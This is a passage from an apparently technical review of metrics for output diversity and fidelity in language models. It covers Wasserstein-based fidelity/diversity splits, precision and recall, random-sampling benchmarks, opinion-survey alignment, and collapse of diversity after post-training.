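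None of these experiments planted rare harmful texts, and Jiang and colleagues show why a distance between whole collections may miss them. They propose a measure that summarizes token clouds much as SOL does, adds the last hidden state, and compares the results with squared MMD. If a fraction ε of a model's texts comes from a faulty distribution R and the rest matches the reference P, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q_\varepsilon)=\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R),$$

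where Q_ε is the model's output distribution. With their kernel, squared MMD is at most 2, so a fault in 1% of texts adds at most 0.0002, and a fault in one text per thousand adds at most 0.000002. They therefore recommend counting such failures directly as well.

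## Separating lost diversity from a shift in content

A transport distance can rise because a model no longer covers part of the reference, or because its outputs have moved to new content. SOL, for example, rose both when a news collection lost its sports articles and when it gained business articles. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) splits W1 into two scores meant to distinguish these cases.

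### Reaching the reference and covering it

Suppose that each output only has to reach the reference somewhere. It then moves to its nearest reference point, even if many outputs end up at one point and none at another. If the model gives probability pᵢ to output xᵢ and the reference points are yⱼ, the cost is

$$N=\sum_i p_i\,\min_j d(x_i,y_j).$$

N is the minimum average distance in Kantorovich's problem without the constraint that each reference point receive exactly its own probability. W1 includes that constraint, which can only increase the minimum, so W1 − N is never negative. N is the distance due to content that the reference lacks, and W1 − N is the extra distance due to having to cover the whole reference.

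Wang and colleagues divide both costs by κ, the average distance between two random draws from the reference, and turn them into scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{fidelity}=e^{-N/\kappa},\qquad \text{diversity}=e^{-(W_1-N)/\kappa}.$$

N cancels when the two are multiplied, so their product is $e^{-W_1/\kappa}$, which is W1 on a different scale.

Take a reference with half its probability at 0 and half at 10. Two random draws are 10 apart half the time, so κ is 5. Four models then score as follows:

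| Model | N | W1 | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Half at 1, half at 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 99% at 0, 1% at 10 | 0 | 4.9 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.37 | 1 |

The split works as intended in the first two rows, but the last row shows a serious weakness. A model that always answers 5 has no variety but gets a perfect diversity score, because 5 is equally far from both reference points and moving its outputs to cover both takes no more total distance than moving each to its nearest point. The diversity score depends on whether the outputs lie nearest to the right reference points in the right proportions, not on how much the outputs differ from one another. An evaluator can catch this failure by comparing the average distance between the model's own outputs, here 0, with κ.

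A shift can also look like lost diversity. In the earlier example, the human answers are spread evenly over 1 to 5, and two models each have a W1 of 1.2 from them. The model that always answers 3 has a fidelity of 1 and a diversity of 0.47, which is reasonable. The model that places every answer 1.2 higher has a fidelity of 0.78 and a diversity of only 0.61. Four of its five answers land within 0.2 of some human answer, but none is nearest to 1 and two are nearest to 5. Fidelity falls only when outputs leave the region that the reference occupies, so a shift within that region lowers diversity instead.

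### Removing and replacing topics

Wang and colleagues first tested the scores on M2D2, a dataset of academic papers and Wikipedia articles sorted by topic. They made five collections from the papers and five from Wikipedia, each with ten randomly drawn topics. They used the first half of every topic as the reference and built ten nested subsets from the second halves, containing one topic, two topics, and so on up to ten. Diversity should rise along this series, while fidelity should stay level because every subset contains only topics that are in the reference.

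They embedded the texts with a small model called E5 and summarized each dataset as a set of clusters, so the points in the formulas were clusters instead of single texts. To check that fidelity responds when it should, they also ran two series in which unrelated topics gradually replaced the reference topics. The table gives the slopes of straight lines fitted to the scores:

| Change in score | Academic papers | Wikipedia |
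|---|---|---|
| Diversity, per topic added | +0.013 to +0.021 | +0.019 to +0.025 |
| Fidelity, per topic added | −0.003 to +0.005 | −0.002 to +0.004 |
| Fidelity, per topic replaced | −0.0096 | −0.0093 |

Diversity rose in all ten collections, with p-values of 0.001 or less. Fidelity had no significant trend in eight. The exceptions were one collection of papers (+0.0054 per topic, p = 0.001) and one from Wikipedia (+0.0023, p = 0.019). The drift in the papers collection is hard to dismiss because it was more than half as fast as the fall in fidelity when topics were replaced, even though the content's faithfulness had not changed. All the p-values are probably too small, because each subset contains the one before it, so the ten scores in a series are not independent.

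### Synthetic math problems

The second experiment tested whether the diversity score gives useful information about training data. GSM8K is a set of school math problems written by people, with about 7,400 for training. Wang and colleagues made seven datasets of about equal size by taking from 0.1% to 10% of these problems as seeds and having GPT-4.1 write variants of each. The narrowest dataset contained 999 variants of each of about seven problems, and the broadest contained nine variants of each of several hundred. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions.

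Wang and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model, on each dataset and tested it on GSM8K's held-out problems. Across the seven datasets, diversity correlated with test accuracy at r = 0.973 (p < 0.001). Fidelity correlated with it at r = −0.670 (p = 0.099), which they count as further evidence that the scores measure different things.

Seven datasets are too few to support that reading of the fidelity result. A standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.95 to 0.17, so a strong negative relationship is quite possible. The correlation for diversity is much less uncertain, with an interval of about 0.82 to 1.00. But the number of seeds drives both diversity and accuracy here, so any measure that rises with the number of seeds would also correlate strongly with accuracy. The experiment shows that the score ranks these datasets sensibly, even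 though the embeddings formed no clear clusters and the researchers had to use single texts, with a Sinkhorn approximation to W1. It doesn't show that the score would beat a simpler one, such as the average distance between problems in a dataset, or predict accuracy for datasets that differ in other ways.

### Style and the choice of reference

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite every GSM8K training problem once and used only the rewrites as the reference for this experiment. They did not use the original problems because GPT-4.1 phrases problems differently from the people who wrote GSM8K, and this difference in style would have mixed with the difference in structure that they wanted to measure. When they swapped the roles and scored the rewrites against each of the seven narrower sets, fidelity rose as the reference became broader, as it should.

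The same problem arises when comparing a chat model's outputs with human text, because style affects embeddings as well as word choice. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) tested thirteen general-purpose embedding models, including two from the E5 family. It found that the embeddings reflect an author's style, and that texts rewritten by language models also carry patterns specific to those models. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six recent models formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map, but those by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 Pro were spread about as widely as human reviews. For those two models, this looks like a shift in style without much loss of variety, although such maps can distort distances.

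Post-training seems to widen the gap between model and human writing. *Do LLMs write like humans?* found that instruction-tuned models use present participial clauses two to five times as often as people do, and that base models imitate human text better, according to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025). *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found base models closest to human writing.

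A difference in style can hide lost diversity as well as lower fidelity. In the earlier example with reference points at 0 and 10, suppose a second coordinate, at right angles to the first, represents style. A model that always gives the content at 0 has a diversity score of 0.37 if its style matches the reference. If its style is 5 units away, N is 5 and W1 is 8.1, so the score rises to 0.54. At 20 units it is 0.79. The score rises because the difference between the model's distances to the two reference points shrinks as the style gap grows. Squared distances would avoid this effect, because the gap would add the same amount to the squared distance to each point.

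An evaluator who wants to know whether a chat model has lost variety in content could therefore copy the GSM8K design by having the model rewrite each human answer once, then comparing the model's own answers with the rewrites. This removes much of the difference in style, but it also removes any variety in style among the human answers, which can be large. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the average distance between two essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an embedding of style, it was 0.348 for people and only 0.089 for models. A chat model could therefore match a rewritten reference perfectly even if all its answers sounded alike. The rewriting may also drop unusual content, which would make the reference too narrow and the diversity score too high,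 so the evaluator should first compare the rewrites with the originals.

### Precision and recall

Scoring quality and coverage separately predates the transport version. Researchers developed precision and recall for image generators, and Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) adapted them to text in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. Precision is the share of the model's texts that lie in the support of the reference, the region where the reference has any probability. Recall is the share of reference texts that lie in the support of the model. Le Bronnec and colleagues estimate each support from samples by drawing a ball around every embedded text, just large enough to reach its fourth-nearest neighbor, and joining the balls. They used 4,000 texts each from the model and the reference, because the estimates leveled off at about 3,000.

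Precision and recall can reveal differences that MAUVE misses. Le Bronnec and colleagues used news articles on world affairs and sport as the reference. One candidate collection contained only world affairs, and another added business and science. MAUVE gave both almost the same score, but recall was lower for the first and precision was lower for the second. MAUVE also showed no clear difference between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral when they continued web texts, although the chat versions had higher precision and lower recall.

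This higher precision is compatible with the finding that base models write more like people. Precision measures only whether a model's texts fall in regions where human texts occur, and a model that overuses a construction can still write texts that a person might have written.

By definition, recall does not depend on how much probability the model gives to each part of its support. A model with 99% of its outputs at 0 and 1% at 10 has a recall of 1, while its diversity in the transport version is 0.38. In practice the two measures differ less, because the size of the balls depends on how densely the samples lie. Wang and colleagues got similar results from both methods on their five Wikipedia collections, so their experiments give little practical reason to prefer transport.

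Another version of precision and recall takes probabilities into account directly. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, use it because changing the temperature leaves a model's support unchanged. For a reference P and a model Q,

$$\text{precision}_\lambda=\sum_x\min\bigl(\lambda P(x),Q(x)\bigr),\qquad \text{recall}_\lambda=\sum_x\min\bigl(P(x),Q(x)/\lambda\bigr).$$

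A large λ reveals texts that the model produces but the reference doesn't, and a small λ shows texts that the model produces too rarely. For the model at 99% and 1%, recall is 0.6 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal one minus the total variation, so they also ignore how far apart the texts are.

Verine and colleagues found that raising the temperature often lowers recall. At most points in a text, only a few tokens are acceptable, and a higher temperature moves probability to the others. The outputs become more varied but cover less of the reference. Entropy would count the added nonsense as diversity, so studies of post-training often measure variety only among outputs that pass a quality check.

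### Sanity checks for fidelity and diversity

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current metrics of this kind are flawed. They collected known failures from the literature, added some of their own, and turned them into simple tests with artificial data and fixed pass marks. They tested six pairs of metrics, none of which uses optimal transport, and every metric failed many tests. One pair was the precision and recall that Le Bronnec and colleagues use. Its recall passed when modes disappeared one at a time, but failed when nine of ten modes gradually lost probability together.

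Wang and colleagues cite this criticism and say they offer no solution to it. They ran none of the tests themselves, but two of their experiments are similar. Their nested subsets resemble the test in which modes disappear one at a time, and their topic replacement resembles a test that combines missing and invented modes. Räisä and colleagues require a change of at least 0.2 when modes are dropped. On the fitted lines, diversity changed by that much in only three of the ten collections. This comparison is rather harsh, though, because real topics overlap more than artificial modes.

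For several other tests, the formulas are simple enough to work out roughly what the scores would be. These values assume 1,000 points on each side and no clustering:

| Test | Required | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the end one of ten evenly spaced modes remains | High fidelity, low diversity | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Normal distribution, moved by 6 standard deviations | Both at most 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
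| The same, with one reference outlier at the model's mean | Both at most 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Model on a circle of radius 0.1, reference on one of radius 1 | Both at most 0.05 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| One coordinate moved by 6, a thousand others identical | Both at most 0.05 | above 0.36 | above 0.36 |

The decomposition passes the dropped-modes test and narrowly fails the one for the moved distribution. The other failures are more worrying. A single outlier raises the fidelity of a completely wrong model from 0.09 to 0.50, because every output now has a reference point nearby. A few AI-written texts in a supposedly human reference could raise a chat model's fidelity in the same way. In the small circle test, another model that stays near the center gets the maximum diversity score. In the last row, a large difference in one coordinate is lost among a thousand others, as a dangerous detail might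 be in a text embedding. Clustering the texts first could improve or worsen these results.

High dimensions also lower the scores of a perfect model. With 1,000 samples on each side from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, fidelity would be about 0.47, since even the nearest reference point is far away. Räisä and colleagues require at least 0.95, and conclude that none of the metrics they tested can be used to judge whether a model is good in absolute terms. The transport scores have the same limitation unless the evaluator also scores a fresh sample from the reference, as Wang and colleagues did for M2D2. Räisä and colleagues accept that an imperfect metric can still be useful to someone who knows which failures matter in their setting.

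The code is public, so running the full set of tests is feasible. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed that precision and recall fail to detect when two distributions are identical and are sensitive to outliers. It proposed density and coverage as replacements, but Räisä and colleagues later found these flawed. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) limited how much any one sample can contribute to either score and tested the new versions. Their fidelity metric passed 19 of 30 criteria and their coverage metric passed 14. They dispute some of the failures. In two of them, coverage was 0.947 and 0.941 for identical distributions, just under the pass mark of 0.95. In another, coverage fell when the model added invented modes, and Salvy and colleagues argue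 that it should, because fewer samples were left for the real ones.

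## Known targets: random draws and human survey answers

Many of the difficulties with text embeddings disappear when a model's outputs are numbers and the evaluator knows the right distribution. W1 then needs no encoder, and any distance beyond sampling noise is the model's error. Researchers have run such tests with random draws, where the target distribution is known exactly, and with survey questions, where large samples of human answers provide an estimate of it.

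### Random numbers on request

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* tests 11 models on 15 standard distributions, including the normal, the Poisson and a biased coin. Each model produced 1,000 draws by batch generation, writing all the numbers in one response, and another 1,000 by independent requests, answering a separate call for each number. The researchers computed W1 and ran a goodness-of-fit test that a perfect sampler would pass about 99% of the time.

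In batch generation, the median model passed one of the 15 tests and the best passed six. With independent requests, ten of the 11 models passed none, and the other passed only the biased-coin test.

That coin should produce a 1 in 70% of draws. A model that always answers 1 therefore has a W1 of about 0.3, the difference between 100% and 70%. Five of the 11 models scored 0.32 with independent requests. They probably answered 1 all 1,000 times, and the reference sample probably contained slightly fewer than 70% ones.

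A thousand true random draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 would have a W1 of about 0.01 from that distribution. One model reached 0.009 when it produced its numbers in a batch. With independent requests, no model got below 0.15, and a model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. The batch result is limited evidence of randomness because W1 ignores the order of the numbers. A model that counted upward from 0.001 to 1.000 would also have a W1 close to zero.

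Another task shows that models can come close to a target's mean and still miss its spread. Six models wrote 1,000 descriptions of a person for an image generator, with instructions to make the heights follow a normal distribution with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The models' mean heights were between 171.3 and 173.0 cm, but their standard deviations were only between 0.9 and 5.6 cm. Llama-3.3-70B had the narrowest spread, with a mean of 172.5 cm and a dispersion ratio of 0.09. If its heights were roughly normal, lost spread would account for 87% of its squared W2 distance from the target.

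The paper reports that average W1 rises from about 0.1 for the simplest distributions to about 1.5 for the most complex. The falling pass rates are better evidence that complex distributions are harder, because W1 has the units of the target and the complex targets are also wider. The chi-square target has a standard deviation of 3.2, compared with 0.29 for the uniform one. The complex group also includes the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The true W1 between it and any finite set of answers is infinite, so the reported values of 2.7 to 8.3 for independent requests depend on the reference sample.

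The paper also finds that W1 rose for two models as the number of draws increased, up to 2,000. In batches, each number depends on the ones before it, so errors can build up, which could explain the rise. But if separate requests really do give independent draws, the expected W1 can only fall or stay level as the sample grows, so a rise must come from chance or from a change in how the service ran the model.

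### A W1 that allows for units and noise

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) corrects W1 for both units and sampling noise. Some of the benchmark's 448 tasks name a distribution, some give a short Python program and ask for one possible output, and some only describe a situation, such as six components that each fail with a small probability. The model answers each task in 100 separate calls at temperature 1.0, and the researchers compare its answers with 10,000 true draws.

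They shuffle the two sets of numbers together 999 times, as in a permutation test, but use the shuffled distances to correct W1 rather than to compute a p-value. Subtracting the mean of the shuffled distances from the observed W1 gives a debiased W1, which averages about zero for a perfect sampler. Dividing the debiased W1 by the standard deviation of the shuffled distances gives a unitless z-score.

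An ordinary random number generator averaged a score of −0.08, so the correction works. For comparison, if the target is spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 has a W1 of 2.5. With 100 true draws, the shuffled distances average about 0.31 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the model's z-score is about 16. In the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 13 on both the text and the code tasks, and GPT-5.4 averaged 9 to 11.

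Like a p-value, the z-score does not show how large a difference is. With 400 answers instead of 100, the model that always answers 5 would get a z-score of about 34 without being any worse. To show how wrong a model is, an evaluator should report the debiased W1.

The benchmark's main score, KS@100, is the share of tasks on which a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not reject the model's 100 answers. The test measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, not the area between them. The threshold is lenient, since at these sample sizes a model passes whenever the gap is below about 22 percentage points, but the best model, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed only 32.6% of the tasks. GPT-4o passed 23.9%, GPT-5.4 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.7%. With only two answers per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.8%, because two plausible answers give almost no information about a distribution.

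Asking for ten numbers per call raised Nemotron's score on the text and code tasks by 17 points, to 52%. This is consistent with the dice study, where batches also did better. The same caution applies, because the test assumes independent draws, but a model could pass it by writing ten well-spaced numbers each time.

The benchmark also compares base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models. Abaskohi and colleagues write that instruction tuning slightly raises KS@100, but the scores in their tables are lower after tuning. The share of text and code tasks passed fell from 16.6% to 13.3% for the first model, from 11.3% to 2.8% for the second and from 17.8% to 16.6% for the third.

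A model that can run code can call a random number generator instead of drawing random numbers itself. No such tool exists for producing the answers of a varied group of people, which many researchers now want from language models.

### Opinion surveys as a reference

The use of W1 for this purpose goes back to Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They built OpinionQA from 1,498 Pew Research Center questions and compared models with the US public and with 60 demographic groups. The ground cost is the number of steps between two options. For a question with N ordered options, the largest possible W1 is N − 1. The alignment score divides by this maximum, subtracts the result from 1 and averages over the set of questions Q:

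$$\text{alignment}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W_1(\text{model}_q,\text{people}_q)}{N_q-1}\right).$$

Alignment scores can look high even when a model always gives the same answer. When people's answers are spread evenly over 1 to 5, the earlier model that always answers 3 has a W1 of 1.2 and an alignment of 0.7. If 60% of people choose "agree" and 10% choose each of the other four options, a model that always answers "agree" gets 0.83. An evaluator should therefore report what the best constant answer would score. For W1, the best constant answer is always the median human answer.

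Santurkar and colleagues present the dataset as a way to examine whose views a model expresses, and they warn against treating it as a benchmark to optimize. Later researchers trained models on survey answers, and their results support this warning.

### Sampling opinions and stating them

You can get an opinion distribution from a model by having it answer many times as individual people or by asking it directly what share of people would choose each option. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call these methods emulation and estimation and test both on 59 four-option Pew questions about economics. They use three pairs of models, each with a base and a post-trained version. The seven conditions are the general public and six groups, such as Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes.

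For emulation, the models answered in free text, as if in an interview, without seeing the options. Another language model then assigned each answer to an option. The post-trained models ran at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. The table gives the average W1 from the human answers, where lower is better:

| Model pair | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, post-trained | Stated distribution, base | Stated distribution, post-trained |
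|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

When the researchers sampled answers, base models were closer to people than post-trained models in every condition. When the models stated a distribution instead, the post-trained version was clearly better in two pairs and practically tied in the third. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on stated distributions, had the lowest W1, at 0.267. The post-trained models therefore seem to encode more about the range of opinion than their sampled answers show.

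A baseline that gives every option 25% has a W1 of 0.582, and two of the three post-trained models did worse than this when sampled. The base models beat the baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons on W1, but in only 11 of 21 on total variation. Their sampled answers often had the wrong share on each option, but the misplaced probability was usually close to the correct option. Total variation matters more to someone who needs the exact share of people choosing "strongly agree".

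Differences between groups were about 70% as large in the base models as among people, and about twice as large in the post-trained models. A post-trained model can therefore make Republicans and Democrats too different from each other while making each group too uniform.

Some of the gap between base and post-trained models may come from the method. Base models continued an interview transcript, while post-trained models were told to play a participant. The model that sorted the answers also agreed only moderately with a human expert (Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). Grief-Albert and colleagues got similar results from the probabilities of the models' first tokens, which need no sorting.

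### A better W1 with less variety

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, reports the clearest case of W1 improving while a model loses variety. The study uses 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey, covering twelve countries and six questions. For each pair, the model reads a description of about 60 words covering the respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general values, then answers the question as that person. Ziaei computes W1 and the dispersion ratio for each question in each country and averages them.

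Four of the models are stages of one training process. It starts from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained to make Tulu 3. Ziaei then trained the DPO version of Tulu 3 further on answers to 15 other survey questions, and did the same with the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B:

| Model | Exact answers correct | W1 | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 |
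| Tulu 3 after SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 after RL | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Tulu 3 DPO, trained on the survey | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO on the survey | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, RL with a frequency reward | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

The largest loss of variety came with SFT, when the dispersion ratio fell from 1.22 to 0.59 and accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. W1 reflected this change, rising from 0.52 to 0.71. Training on the survey then lowered W1 from 0.69 to 0.55, but the dispersion ratio fell further, from 0.64 to 0.50. W1 alone would therefore not show that this training had moved the model further from people in the variety of its answers.

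W1 can improve in this way because it combines errors of location and spread in one number. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over 1 to 5, and a model answers 4 half the time and 5 half the time. Its W1 is 1.5 and its dispersion ratio is 0.35. After more training it always answers 3. W1 falls to 1.2 because the model's mean is now correct, but the dispersion ratio falls to 0. With normally distributed answers, a model with exactly the right spread but a mean that is off by more than about 0.8 standard deviations has a worse W1 than a model that always gives the correct mean.

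The base model and the survey-trained Tulu also have nearly the same W1 (0.52 and 0.55), although one has too much spread and the other has half as much as people do. W1 cannot show which kind of error a model makes, as in the earlier example of swapping a model with its reference.

The evidence is firmer for the loss of spread than for the drop in W1. Ziaei's 95% interval for the change in Tulu's dispersion ratio runs from −0.17 to −0.13. The intervals for W1 before training (0.55 to 0.86) and after it (0.44 to 0.68) overlap, and there is no interval for the change itself. But W1 also fell in both comparable Qwen runs, one with SFT and one with DPO, as did the dispersion ratio.

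### Why training on answers removes spread

The most extreme loss of dispersion came from a reward that Ziaei designed to preserve the human distribution. During RL, Qwen earned more for answers that more people in that country had given, with a maximum of 1 for the most common one. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, A earns 1 and B earns 0.67. A model that matches the human shares then averages 0.87, but one that always answers A averages 1. The reward therefore favors collapse onto the most common answer. The dispersion ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21, even though W1 improved from 1.01 to 0.84.

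DPO has a similar effect. In Ziaei's version, the preferred answer in each pair is the respondent's own, and the rejected one is a different answer that someone else gave. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, A is the preferred answer in 70% of the pairs. DPO's best fit to these pairs raises the log-odds of A over B by log(0.7/0.3) divided by a setting called β. Ziaei set β to 0.05, so the increase is about 17. A model that started with no preference would then give A more than 20 million times the probability of B. Training stops long before this point, but every step pushes the model toward the majority answer.

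### Greedy decoding and the temperature check

Ziaei used greedy decoding for the main results, so the model always gave its most probable answer. This makes the dispersion ratio harder to interpret. A model that correctly assigned answer A a probability of 70% for a certain kind of person would answer A for every such person. Any spread in the answers therefore comes from differences between the descriptions.

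Ziaei estimated how much spread a perfect predictor would show if it gave one answer per description. People's answers vary both between groups with different descriptions and within groups that share one, and such a predictor can reproduce only the variance between groups. Its dispersion ratio would average 0.31. The survey-trained Tulu's ratio is higher, at 0.50, so a ratio below 1 under greedy decoding does not by itself show that the model has lost knowledge of how opinions vary.

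The temperature check is better evidence. At a temperature of 1.0, a model with the right probabilities for each kind of person would have a ratio near 1. The survey-trained Tulu changed only 3.7% of its answers and had a ratio of 0.51, while its W1 moved from 0.55 to 0.54. The DPO version of Qwen's ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, and its W1 stayed at 0.73. These two models therefore put nearly all their probability on one answer. Ziaei did not repeat the check on the base model or the earlier Tulu stages, so the fall from 1.22 to 0.59 applies only to greedy decoding. The base model's high ratio also means that it exaggerated the differences between people. Its average error per respondent was 1.12 points, compared with 0.93 after SFT.

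The loss varied widely across countries. The survey-trained Tulu had dispersion ratios between 0.70 and 0.87 for Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but only 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. Greedy decoding cannot explain the two low ratios, because a perfect one-answer predictor would reach 0.38 in Ethiopia and 0.31 in Nigeria. The divide between countries was absent in the base model and appeared with SFT.

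The models' answers collapsed most completely on a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-trained Tulu answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o's answers also had no spread. In Kenya, the human answers had a mean of 3.44 and a standard deviation of 2.95. Because 1 is the end of the scale, every human answer is at or above the model's, so W1 equals the difference in means, 2.44, and adds no further information.

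Answers can also regain spread without reflecting much understanding. Ziaei took one answer in 20 from the untrained Qwen 3.5 9B, a much less accurate model, and the rest from the survey-trained Tulu. This raised the dispersion ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 and lowered W1 from 0.54 to 0.51 on held-out data. Asking GPT-4o to state a distribution and drawing answers from that distribution lowered W1 from 0.63 to 0.57, but raised the dispersion ratio from 0.61 to 1.34. On the importance of family, where almost everyone agrees, the answers had twice the spread of human answers. A dispersion ratio near 1 is therefore also a poor target on its own, since a model can reach it by adding noise.

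### Mean and dispersion in management decisions

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found a similar pattern in decisions about inventory, auctions and supply chains. They gave 11 models the instructions from nine published experiments and checked whether the models reproduced the original findings. Larger models often did, with Qwen 2.5 72B succeeding on seven of the nine, but the distributions of the models' decisions matched the human ones much less closely. In one experiment, participants chose how much stock to order before knowing the demand. People's orders covered a wide range, while those of four strong models clustered on a few values.

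To find the source of the gap, Zhang and colleagues compared the difference in means with the difference in standard deviations. For Llama 3.3 70B, they attribute more than 70% of W1 to the difference in standard deviations in four of the nine experiments. In two others, the difference in means contributed more. These shares are approximate because, unlike the parts of squared W2, the two differences do not add up to W1. For the model that always answers 3, the difference in standard deviations is 1.41, which is already more than its W1 of 1.2.

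They then told the model to explain its reasoning before each decision. This often lowered W1, but mostly by moving the mean. For example, in an inventory experiment with two payment schemes, average orders moved closer to the human averages, rising from 9.2 to 10.0 units under one scheme and from 7.9 to 9.5 under the other. The dispersion improved in only some experiments. When the model's reasoning justified repeating the same decision from round to round, its distribution was usually further from the human one, whereas people kept adjusting after a bad result, even when this did not help them.

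In this second setting, with different models and no training, W1 again fell mainly because the mean of the outputs moved closer to the reference mean. A lower W1 after a change of prompt or training is therefore weak evidence that a model's outputs have become more varied.

### How answers go together

A simulated population can have a W1 of 0 on every question and still misrepresent how each person's answers relate to each other. Suppose half of a real population supports only policy A and the other half supports only policy B. If each simulated person decides on A and B by separate coin flips, W1 is 0 on both questions, but a quarter of the simulated people support both policies and another quarter support neither.

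W1 can detect this if the evaluator compares pairs of answers instead of single ones. If the ground cost is the number of answers that differ, W1 is 0.5, because half of the simulated people would have to change one answer. But with hundreds of questions, the number of possible combinations is enormous, and W1 becomes hard to estimate from samples, as it generally is in high dimensions.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses correlations instead. It compares two ways of making a small model answer 193 World Values Survey questions like a particular group. The first is a prompt that describes the group, and the second is OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model fine-tuned on what members of each group had written on Reddit. OpinionGPT was closer to the human answers for eight of ten groups, measured by W1 for ordered questions and total variation for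 the rest.

The researchers then computed how strongly the average answers to each pair of ordered questions correlated across the ten groups, and compared the models' correlations with those of people. On this measure, OpinionGPT agreed less with the human data (0.090) than the prompted model did (0.158). Two random halves of the human data agreed at 0.999, so both methods failed to reproduce most of the structure. Which method did better is less certain, because OpinionGPT was slightly closer in the size of the correlations. The correlations also describe differences between ten overlapping groups, such as men and Germans, rather than between individuals. Studying individuals would require a model to answer the whole survey as one person, with each answer depending on the previous ones.

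Averaging over groups can also hide changes in which groups a model misrepresents most. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, measured W1 for 63 combinations of country, sex, age and education, then fine-tuned each model on its five worst groups. For the Polish model Bielik 11B, average W1 fell by 16.8% and all five groups improved. But its worst errors moved from older Americans to older Chinese people, and none of the groups that were worst before fine-tuning were among the worst afterwards.

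### Open-ended answers and rare harm

Surveys have fixed, ordered answer options, which make W1 easy to use but limit what the surveys can reveal. A model that picks "agree" as often as people do might still give the same two reasons every time someone asks it to explain. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that closed questions may miss misalignment that appears in open-ended settings.

Surveys are even less suited to finding rare harmful outputs. A model that follows the rules of the test can only choose from the listed options, and none of them is a dangerous instruction or a threat. A change in one answer per thousand would add at most 0.004 to W1 on a scale from 1 to 5, far less than the errors in these studies. Evaluators also tend to discard answers that don't fit the format. Ziaei excluded responses that a program could not read, which removed 16% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If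 unusual behavior is more common among such responses, the distance omits the cases that matter most for safety.

Human answers are also not always the right standard. A simulation of Kenyan public opinion should include people who say that beating a wife is sometimes justifiable, but an assistant giving advice in its own voice should not reproduce that distribution. For the assistant, a lower W1 on this question would be a worse result.

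## The base model as reference: diversity before and after post-training

Studies that compare a model with its own base model find that post-training makes answers to the same prompt much more alike. Most measure variety before and after post-training, not a transport distance between the two sets of answers. They disagree about whether the lost variety was worth keeping.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras made the most detailed comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They tested 13 published versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 15 tasks that include math, code, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. If a model reasoned before answering, they measured only the final answer.

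### Average pairwise distance and the Vendi score

Their main measure is the average cosine distance between answers to the same prompt. With e_i for the embedding of answer i, scaled to length 1, and K answers,

$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}e_i\cdot e_j.$$

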